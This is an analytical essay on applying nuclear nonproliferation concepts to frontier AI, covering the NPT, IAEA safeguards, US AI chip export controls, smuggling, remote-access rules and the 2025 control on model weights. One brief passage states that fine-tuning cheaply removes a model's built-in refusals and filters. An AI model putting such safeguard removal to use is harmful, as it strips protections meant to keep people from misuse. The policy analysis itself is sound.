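# Nuclear nonproliferation concepts applied to frontier AI, and where they fail to fit

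## How nuclear nonproliferation works, and why analysts applied it to AI

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states and to armed groups. Governments pursue it through a treaty that almost every country has joined, an inspection agency in Vienna, export rules that the main sellers of nuclear equipment share, and alliances that give members less reason to build their own bomb. Nine states hold nuclear weapons today (Russia, the United States, France, the United Kingdom, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea), far fewer than forecasters in the 1960s expected.

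Since 2022, analysts and governments have tried to apply the tools of nuclear nonproliferation to advanced AI. In AI, proliferation means the spread of a dangerous capability, such as hacking computer networks or making a pathogen, to more states, groups or people. Whether the tools suit AI depends partly on the nature of AI and partly on why they worked for nuclear weapons, a question historians and political scientists have long studied.

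### The treaty and the inspectors

Nuclear nonproliferation centres on the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose eleven articles are published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. It opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify (the United States, Russia as heir to the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China), and no other country can gain that status by testing a device later.

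The rest of the treaty is a bargain between the five and everyone else. The five promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help any other state make them. Everyone else promises not to make or acquire them, and to accept inspection of all nuclear material in civilian use. In exchange, every party keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and parties able to help others develop it agree to do so. All parties also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament and an end to the arms race, with no deadline. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

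Disarmament is the part of the bargain that has gone worst. According to Carl Robichaud, who co-leads nuclear grantmaking at Longview Philanthropy, the United States and the Soviet Union still had some 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended (*Asterisk* magazine, 2023). The conferences that review the treaty have failed three times running, in 2015, 2022 and May 2026. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the latest deadlock to Iran. Negotiators had already weakened the text considerably. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) noted that they had dropped a call for Russia and the United States to replace New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which expired in February.

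The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses declarations, accounting and inspections, together called safeguards, to check whether a state has diverted civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, but the agreements differ a lot. The IAEA's *Legally bound* explains that the five nuclear-weapon states accept inspections voluntarily, while India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept them only for particular facilities and items.

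Under a basic agreement, the state declares which sites inspectors will see. This proved to be a weakness in the 1990s, when the agency discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a hidden weapons programme. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and 144 states had one in force by mid-2025. Even so, inspection works only where a government lets inspectors in. In June 2026 the agency's director general told its board that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's 440 kg of highly enriched uranium for a year (IAEA, 2026).

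### Trigger lists and supplier groups

The system's export controls grew out of one paragraph in Article III of the treaty. It bars parties from supplying fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains a bomb's chain reaction), or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making it, to any state outside the five nuclear-weapon states unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards. The treaty's drafters did not define which equipment counted, so from 1971 fifteen supplier states met informally in Vienna to decide, with the Swiss professor Claude Zangger as chair. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, they agreed in 1972 on two memoranda, which became the "trigger list", so called because exporting anything on it triggers safeguards. The recipient state must not use the goods for explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards on them, and may resell them only to states that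 also accept safeguards. Eight governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom, committed themselves to these rules in letters to the IAEA on 22 August 1974, which open the agency's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974).

That same year India tested a nuclear device. Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, traces the plutonium to a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. Seven supplier governments began meeting in London in 1975, partly to bring in suppliers such as France that had not yet joined the treaty. By 1978 they had their own list, with extra conditions on enrichment and reprocessing, the two processes that yield bomb fuel. The governments became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members.

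Iraq's weapons programme exploited another gap by buying items that no list covered and using them to build items on the trigger list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* gives this as the reason for a second list in 1992. That list covers dual-use goods, such as certain valves, pumps and lasers, which have both civilian and military uses.

A control list of this kind names the goods, software and technology that need an export licence, and most entries set technical limits so that only the more advanced versions are covered. Governments cannot foresee everything a weapons programme might buy, so members may also refuse to export an unlisted item if they suspect the buyer wants it for a bomb. This is called an end-use control. Members tell one another which sales they have refused, because a buyer turned away by one country could otherwise try another.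 The group's technical experts also discuss removing items from the list once they have spread too widely to control.

The system depends on its members' goodwill. They decide by consensus, the guidelines have no legal force until each government writes them into national law, and no one checks whether members apply them properly. Russia sold fuel and equipment to India, and China sold reactors to Pakistan, both claiming exceptions that other members thought did not apply. In 2008 the group exempted India from the rule that a buyer must put all its nuclear sites under safeguards. Reitmann writes that members now share less information with governments they regard as rivals.

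Critics have long complained that the lists hamper developing countries' access to nuclear energy. Reitmann is sceptical, noting that in 2022 export controls of every kind covered about 2% of the European Union's exports, and authorities refused 0.04%.

### Scarce fuel and reluctant buyers

The expertise to design a nuclear bomb is available, and the major obstacle is producing the fissile material, according to a primer published by PBS. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a weapon needs, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. Separating it from the rest is slow and costly because the two isotopes are so alike. Fissile material also leaves traces, which inspectors collect by wiping surfaces with cloth, and the IAEA's laboratory can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium in a sample. Governments could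 therefore still control who had fissile material after the secret of the bomb leaked, as it did within a few years.

Supply controls are only part of the explanation, and perhaps the smaller part. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. The secret study behind his warning listed eight likely new nuclear states by 1973, including Sweden, Australia, Japan and Germany. After the Indian test the CIA listed ten more countries with the means and motive. Since 1974 only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built weapons, and South Africa dismantled its six.

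Robichaud argues in Asterisk that most governments weighed the benefits and drawbacks of the bomb and decided against it. The United States influenced these decisions by offering to defend allies that gave up nuclear ambitions, and the Soviet Union suppressed such ambitions inside its own bloc. Sanctions and the threat of force also discouraged governments from seeking the bomb, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring the weapon, tied to the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, may have mattered more than any of these. He also cites the historian Jonathan Hunt, whose archival work suggests that side bargains within alliances restrained regional powers. As a hedge, about two dozen countries still keep some of the capacity needed to build a nuclear weapon. Those closest to having one are called threshold states, which could build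 a weapon quickly but have so far been unwilling to.

Robichaud acknowledges that he is simplifying a large literature, and no one can test how the Cold War would have gone without export controls. Still, his account suggests caution in applying this history elsewhere, because trigger lists made nuclear weapons harder and more expensive to acquire when most governments had decided they could do without them. If demand had stayed as high as Kennedy feared, the same lists might have done much less to prevent proliferation.

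### The ingredients of a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers make one by running a vast amount of text and other data through specialised chips, using algorithms that determine how the model changes as it learns. The chips perform an enormous number of arithmetic operations, called the training compute and counted in FLOP. The researcher Ben Buchanan popularised the term "AI triad" for data, algorithms and computing power. CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, from 2023, described data and algorithms as essentially impossible to control, but chips as easier to control because only a handful of companies made the powerful ones.

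Training a model produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, copy it at almost no cost and alter it through further training, called fine-tuning. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep their models closed and sell hosted access, which means customers send requests over the internet and the developer can monitor use, refuse requests and cut people off. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that very little can stop a model from spreading after open release, and that fine-tuning easily and cheaply removes its model protections (the developer's built-in refusals and filters). Closed models can also leak. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told CyberScoop that it would take only one person to leak the file.

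### Who carried the ideas over

The best-known proposal came from the AI industry. In May 2023 OpenAI's founders, including chief executive Sam Altman, wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for efforts to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, backed the idea. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also pointed to the IAEA when an interviewer asked whether he feared ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who was later troubled by the atomic bomb he helped build.

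Several worries lay behind these calls. Leading AI scientists had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Security analysts had a narrower fear that a model might give a small group skills that only states or trained specialists used to have. Klyman and Piliero note that a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and raise the possibility of a massive cyberattack. This fear departs from the nuclear precedent, since the 1968 treaty is a contract among governments and inspectors spend their time on governments' material. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, makes keeping dangerous AI from "rogue actors" one of its three parts and proposes to do so through chip controls, protection of model weights and technical barriers to misuse.

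Chips attracted the most attention because they seemed to be AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. They are physical objects, and their supply chain runs through a few firms. Nvidia dominates the design, TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Each of these inputs is a chokepoint, meaning it has so few suppliers that controlling them controls who can build the product. In October 2022 the US government banned sales to China of the most powerful chips and of the equipment for making them. Other supplier countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, supported the ban.

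In the same CyberScoop article, Scharre sketched how such a ban might grow into a fuller regime. Governments would track chips, license the data centres where developers train models and monitor who trains the most capable ones. Countries that joined would get easier access to those models for peaceful work, an incentive he copied from the nuclear bargain. Robichaud doubted that it would attract anyone. States go to the IAEA for help with radiotherapy and power plants, but he saw no clear reason why they would need an agency to get useful AI.

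*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and sorts them into four groups, which cover the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The table draws mainly on this survey by Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University.

| Nuclear tool | What it does | Proposed AI counterpart | Described by |
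|---|---|---|---|
| Control of fissile material | Keeps bomb fuel from new owners | Control of advanced chips and their supply chain | Hatz |
| Supplier group with shared lists | Stops buyers from shopping around | "Chips for Peace": member states withhold key inputs from non-members, regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits | Hatz |
| IAEA safeguards | Check that civilian material stays civilian | Licences for data centres and monitoring of who trains very capable models | CyberScoop |
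| The treaty's right to civilian use | Rewards states that give up the bomb | Easier access to capable models for peaceful work | CyberScoop |
| The treaty's split between possessors and others | Caps the number of nuclear-weapon states | "NPT+": limited spread of advanced AI, norms of use and shared benefits | Hatz |
| Permissive action links, the codes that lock a warhead | Stop unauthorised use | A technical lock on AI systems that rivals would share with each other | Klyman and Piliero |
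| Mutual assured destruction | Deters a first strike | "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction": each power could attack the other's AI infrastructure to stop a bid for dominance | Hatz |
| International ownership of atomic energy, which the US proposed in 1946 and the Soviet Union rejected | Would have put dangerous work under one world body | An international monopoly over key computing resources | Hatz |

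Hatz describes no AI counterpart to the security guarantee, the promise of protection that made allies willing to go without nuclear weapons. Benefit-sharing comes closest, since it also gives a state less reason to build its own frontier AI.

She defends the comparison on modest grounds. Many of the writers she reviews use nuclear history for its vocabulary, to widen the range of policies people will discuss, or as a warning. She also thinks it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That seems fair, but she included only works that draw lessons for AI from a nuclear case or theory, so her count cannot show how many specialists consider the comparison a waste of time. Her sources often acknowledge its limits. She treats a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues on governing computing power as the main statement of the comparison between chips and uranium. They concede that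 chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

### Three objections

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz reject the whole approach in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, June 2025). They would rather build on standards bodies and sector regulators, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration, and they think work on an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from those bodies.

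Their first objection is that AI is general-purpose. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most consequential use of nuclear fission is in weapons. AI has uses in nearly every sector, and they expect even armed forces to use it mostly in roles such as decision support. Klyman and Piliero add that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade, so inspectors can watch for that level of enrichment, but no particular mode or capability separates a harmful AI system from a harmless one. If that is right, controls strict enough to stop a dangerous user will also restrict many ordinary ones.

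Kahn and Horowitz also argue that AI has no input that its owners can reliably keep from others. A supplier cartel works only if its members control something that nobody can do without. Chips come closest, but Kahn and Horowitz point to reports of large-scale smuggling into China, expect Chinese firms to learn to make the chips they cannot buy, and note that better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Trained models are software that can be copied without limit, and companies make money by distributing them. On this view, export controls can delay the spread of a technology but not prevent it. A chip ban that held a determined rival back for many years would be evidence against this claim.

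Their remaining objection is that the value of AI rises continuously with performance, as with engines or electricity. By contrast, a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes how other states treat it. They allow that superintelligence might give a lasting advantage to whoever reached it first, but in 2025 they regarded it as an unproven idea. Until superintelligence exists, a model somewhat behind the best may be good enough for most business, crime and military work, and there is no single moment of acquisition for a control to prevent.

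## US controls on AI chips since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced chips from China. Withholding a technology from chosen countries or users is called denial. This policy has been the one large test of Kahn and Horowitz's claim that AI has no input its owners can reliably withhold.

US controls on AI chips began with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports. BIS cited China's military modernisation and its strategy of "military-civil fusion", which puts civilian technology to military use. The rule combined a control-list entry for chips above a set performance with an end-use control on items bound for a Chinese supercomputer, two methods that nuclear suppliers had also come to use together.

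### A supply chain with few owners

Nvidia's chips come from TSMC, a foundry, or company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML builds. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside each processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of that memory.

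Advanced chipmaking holds roughly the position that enrichment holds in the nuclear system. Uranium ore and silicon are both common, but the ability to process them is scarce. ASML and TSMC lead because they spent decades and many billions of dollars learning to do something difficult, not because they have a natural monopoly. A rival with enough money and patience could in principle learn it too.

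US law reaches chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology or tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security widened this rule in December 2024 and began to control high-bandwidth memory at the same time. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a guide from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the aim as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine to China. The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, whereas the United States leads the chip controls and its allies follow with varying enthusiasm.

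Foundries can be deceived about their customers. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made part inside a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC had been barred from supplying Huawei for years. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, which requires foundries and chip packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise.

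### How the list defines a chip

BIS needed a definition that would cover the chips in AI data centres but not those in ordinary computers. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by length gives it the same score for both.

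The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each under the TPP limit, and a buyer could wire them together.

For example, the datasheet for Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half the work because many of the numbers are zero. The rule counts performance without this shortcut, which is 989.5 trillion. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 15,832, and dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 19.4. The H20, which Nvidia later designed for China, does 148 trillion such operations per second on a chip of the same size, for a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9.

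The limits date from October 2023. A chip designed for data centres comes under control if it meets any one of these tests:

| Test | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Meets it, with 15,832 | Misses it, with 2,368 |
| TPP of 2,400 or more, and density of 1.6 or more | Meets it | Misses it by 32 points of TPP |
| TPP of 1,600 or more, and density of 3.2 or more | Meets it | Misses it, with a density of 2.9 |

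The H100's total processing performance (TPP) is more than three times the highest limit. The H20's is 1.3% below the middle limit, almost certainly by design.

### Chips designed around the limits

The H20 was Nvidia's second attempt to design around the rules. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia first responded with the H800, which was as powerful as an H100 but had a slower connection, so Chinese companies could legally buy nearly the same chip for about a year.

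The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the entry for AI chips. BIS dropped connection speed as a test and added performance density, as JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* explains. The change ended sales of the H800, and Nvidia then reduced the chip's computing performance to produce the H20.

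BIS had still not limited memory. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, but it reads from memory faster, at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35. Training depends heavily on arithmetic, but running a finished model for users often depends more on memory, because the chip has to reread the model's weights for every word it produces. The H20 was therefore quite good at a large part of AI work despite its low TPP.

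In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China after all, this time citing the chip's memory and connection speeds. Nvidia warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In July the government said it would allow sales, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China in return for licences. By then Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the chip and were discouraging firms from buying it.

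Because export limits are published, chip designers know exactly what they can still sell and can redesign their products to comply. Nuclear control lists have the same weakness, but nuclear suppliers never had a customer as large as the Chinese internet industry to redesign for.

### Smuggling and location checks

Estimates of chip smuggling are very rough, mostly because smuggling is hard to observe. A chip in an unmarked server leaves no traces comparable to those that make uranium detectable. The Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

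Court cases give firmer evidence about smuggling methods. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer, including its co-founder, over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*, a digest of news reports, says that smugglers usually send servers through intermediary companies in third countries. In November the US government blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that investigators had suspected of diversion for more than two years. Nvidia said it had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025.

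The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a newer kind of evidence, from a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained on Blackwell, a generation of Nvidia chips that the United States has never let China buy. This would be a rare case of inspectors identifying a product's origin by examining it. The finding does not prove smuggling, however, because Chinese companies could rent Blackwell chips abroad until November 2026.

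Some members of Congress want chips to report where they are. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location software, which it offers to customers as an option. It opposes bills that would make such checks compulsory, including the Chip Security Act, which gained momentum in late 2026. Location checks could reveal that a chip is missing but would not recover it.

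### The H200 licences

In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 matches the H100 in processing power and has more and faster memory, so it far exceeds the limits that the H20 was built to stay under. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for such sales, but in January 2026 it began to judge applications case by case for the H200 and similar chips, such as AMD's MI325X.

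Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions on H200 sales to China. Sales could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, a laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and buyers had to follow screening procedures. The chips also had to pass through the United States, which let the government collect a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for months that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese competitors.

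In November 2026 Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his legal powers to publish the licence records, as the committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026 companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved about 879,000, roughly a quarter. According to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of companies it believes have military backing. Chris McGuire, a former US official, asked whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review.

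Very few of these chips reached mainland China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that none had arrived by May, and that Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very small. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences issued by China. By November several internet companies had obtained about 10,000 chips each, and Reuters reported that some 600,000 more were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them in.

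Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales covered all 600,000 chips, each chip would have sold for $4,000, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Most of the Hong Kong stock therefore cannot be part of those sales. Either Nvidia had not yet counted it as revenue or the Reuters figure is too high. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason.

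For most of 2026, Beijing restricted China's supply of H200s more than Washington did. Most governments decided they could do without nuclear weapons, but China strongly wants AI chips and would rather make them itself.

### Rented chips

A Chinese company can train a model on chips in another country by renting time on them and sending its data and instructions over the internet. A bomb maker cannot use enriched uranium remotely in this way.

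In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that this wording did not clearly cover a data centre that kept the chips and sold their computing power. BIS had also advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

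The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total. Operators must add up the computing power of linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting its work between them. Operators also need a licence if they start serving Chinese customers above the limit after buying their chips. Those already doing so have 90 days to get one.

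The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, close to the 758 calculated above. Running at full speed for 90 days, that many chips would perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a useful model but well short of the largest training runs. But the cap applies to each data centre or linked group, so a company could still rent less than the cap from each of several unconnected providers.

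John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called the rule "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China". The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. If that is even roughly right, renting had become a much bigger channel than licensed sales, which were $2.4 billion a quarter. Kress expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the same chips.

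The rule's legal basis is open to doubt. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always covered rental, which would make years of openly sold services illegal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to restrict rental. The firm also sees signs of a split within the government, because the announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

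### Buying time or speeding substitution

Supporters of the controls argue that they slow China's progress. China can still make AI chips, but fewer and worse ones, and a delay of a few years may matter a great deal in a fast-moving field. Opponents argue that the controls guarantee Chinese chipmakers a captive market, and that the United States will lose both sales and the leverage that came with them.

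Early figures supported the case for the controls. In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters the group had catalogued, and China had 15%. The catalogue covered only 10–20% of the world total, and it cannot show how much China would have had without the controls. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

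Production has since grown. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies Kessler's estimate was too low. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero, and by August 2026 James was saying that domestic chips had cornered the market.

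Chinese companies may be buying mostly domestic chips and still have much less computing power than they want. Huawei's 910C does roughly three-quarters as much arithmetic as an H200. If the Reuters report is accurate, the chips waiting in Hong Kong could provide more computing power than all the 910Cs Huawei planned to make that year. Chinese analysts in Tao (2026), *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, concede that tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing power. They also think demand for affordable AI services in China could speed the shift to domestic chips.

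Much of the disagreement is about what China would have done without the controls. Beijing set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before they began. When Washington finally allowed sales of the H200, Beijing turned most of the chips away. Supporters of the controls can take this as proof that selling chips to China does not make it dependent on American suppliers. Opponents can reply that the controls caused the refusal, because three years of changing rules had taught Beijing not to rely on those suppliers. Both readings fit the facts, and I know of no evidence that favors either one.

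The argument that export controls encourage domestic substitutes is stronger against controls on chips than against controls on the machines that make them. Banning Nvidia sales gives Huawei more customers, but banning sales of ASML's best machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has produced advanced chips since 2023 by exposing each layer several times on older equipment, which is slower and ruins more chips. High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck. If the controls have slowed China, the restrictions on machines and memory probably contributed more than the limits on total processing performance (TPP). Better algorithms also let developers do more with the chips they have, which shortens any delay from the controls.

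### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

One difference between chips and nuclear material is the volume of civilian trade. Few civilian users need highly enriched uranium, but BIS approved more than 800,000 chips for Chinese companies in six months, and the buyers included a carmaker and a ride-hailing firm. Chip regulators have to separate a great many ordinary customers from a few dangerous ones, and many customers are both. For example, the remote-access rule exempts systems that recommend products or videos, but those systems can run on the same chips as a frontier model, so someone has to know what the customer is using the chips for.

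Chips also become obsolete much faster than bomb fuel. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so bomb fuel made in 1960 would still work today. The H200 was the best AI chip Nvidia sold in 2024, and by late 2026 it was two generations behind, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. This partly helps the controls, because a smuggled stockpile loses value and a buyer has to keep smuggling to stay near the frontier. But it also means that a government has to maintain the controls indefinitely. If it relaxes them for two years, its rival can buy a whole new generation of chips, and even if it keeps them in place, it has to redraw its limits as the best chips become ordinary.

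The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. This gives nuclear inspectors a fixed threshold, because the physics behind it does not change. The 12 million TPP threshold in the remote-access rule is an attempt at the same kind of number for AI, but how much a developer can do with that amount of computing power depends on algorithms, which improve every year.

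## The US control on model weights, January to May 2025

Chip controls are an indirect way to control the models a buyer could train. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to control the models directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, the US list of dual-use items that need an export licence. The law firm Steptoe's note *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes this as the first export control on AI model weights. The government abandoned the control four months later, before any exporter had to comply.

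BIS chose the weights because the other parts of a model are easier to obtain. Developers often publish their architecture and code, and a competitor can frequently work out the rest, but producing good weights takes thousands of advanced chips and months of computing. BIS was especially worried that a leak would be permanent, because a terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights could keep using all of the model's capabilities.

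### What the entry covered

Entry 4E091 covered a model's "parameters", which BIS defined as any value learned during training. It applied if the developer had used 10²⁶ or more operations to train the model and had not published the weights. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and curating data.

A developer would have to run about 13,000 Nvidia H100 chips at full speed for 90 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs fall well short of full speed, so the developer would need two or three times as many chips.

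BIS saw no point in controlling smaller models, because copies were already on servers around the world and foreign developers had their own. It conceded that these models had shown "concerning capabilities", but expected the next generation, trained with 10²⁶ operations, to make weapons and cyberattacks significantly easier. The threshold therefore reflected where a control might still work as much as where the danger began. Nuclear suppliers weigh availability in a similar way when they consider removing an item from their control lists because it has spread too widely.

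### Open-weight and fine-tuned models

The control exempted open-weight models of any size. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that "for now" the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. Small research groups used open models to study safety, and small firms had built many of the leading translation apps on them.

A company can download an open model, train it further and keep the result private. BIS exempted such models if the extra training used no more compute than a fixed allowance or 25% of a reference amount, whichever was higher. BIS's explanation gives the fixed allowance as 2 × 10²⁵ operations, but *The Parting Blow*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, gives 2.5 × 10²⁵, a quarter of the main threshold.

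BIS also wanted to exempt closed models weaker than the best open one, since nobody has a reason to steal a model when a better one is free. But it defined this exemption by training operations too, leaving out any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most capable open model on common benchmarks. ArentFox Schiff notes that the limit could therefore rise as open models improved.

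On a literal reading, though, the limit would rise only if matching the best open model took more computing. Suppose a company trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a rival then published the weights of a better model trained with only 10²⁵. The closed model would no longer be worth stealing, but its developer would still need a licence to export it. Five days after the rule appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a strong open model trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

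### Who needed a licence

The entry applied worldwide, with exceptions for recipients based in the United States and 18 listed partners: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and 12 countries in Western Europe and Scandinavia.

| Recipient of the weights | Treatment under entry 4E091 |
|---|---|
| Company based in the United States or a listed partner, storing them outside embargoed countries | No licence, if it met security requirements |
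| Company based anywhere else | Licence, which BIS presumed it would refuse |
| Anyone in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | Licence, which BIS presumed it would refuse |
| Foreign employee of a company based in the United States or a listed partner | No licence |
| Customer with hosted access only | No new restriction |

US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, called a deemed export. Without the exception for employees, AI companies would have needed licences for many of their own researchers.

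BIS deliberately did not restrict hosted access. It wanted to control where the weights were stored while letting customers everywhere keep using the models over the internet. A user in a country that could not receive the weights could therefore still use the model, and only the developer's model protections and monitoring guarded against misuse.

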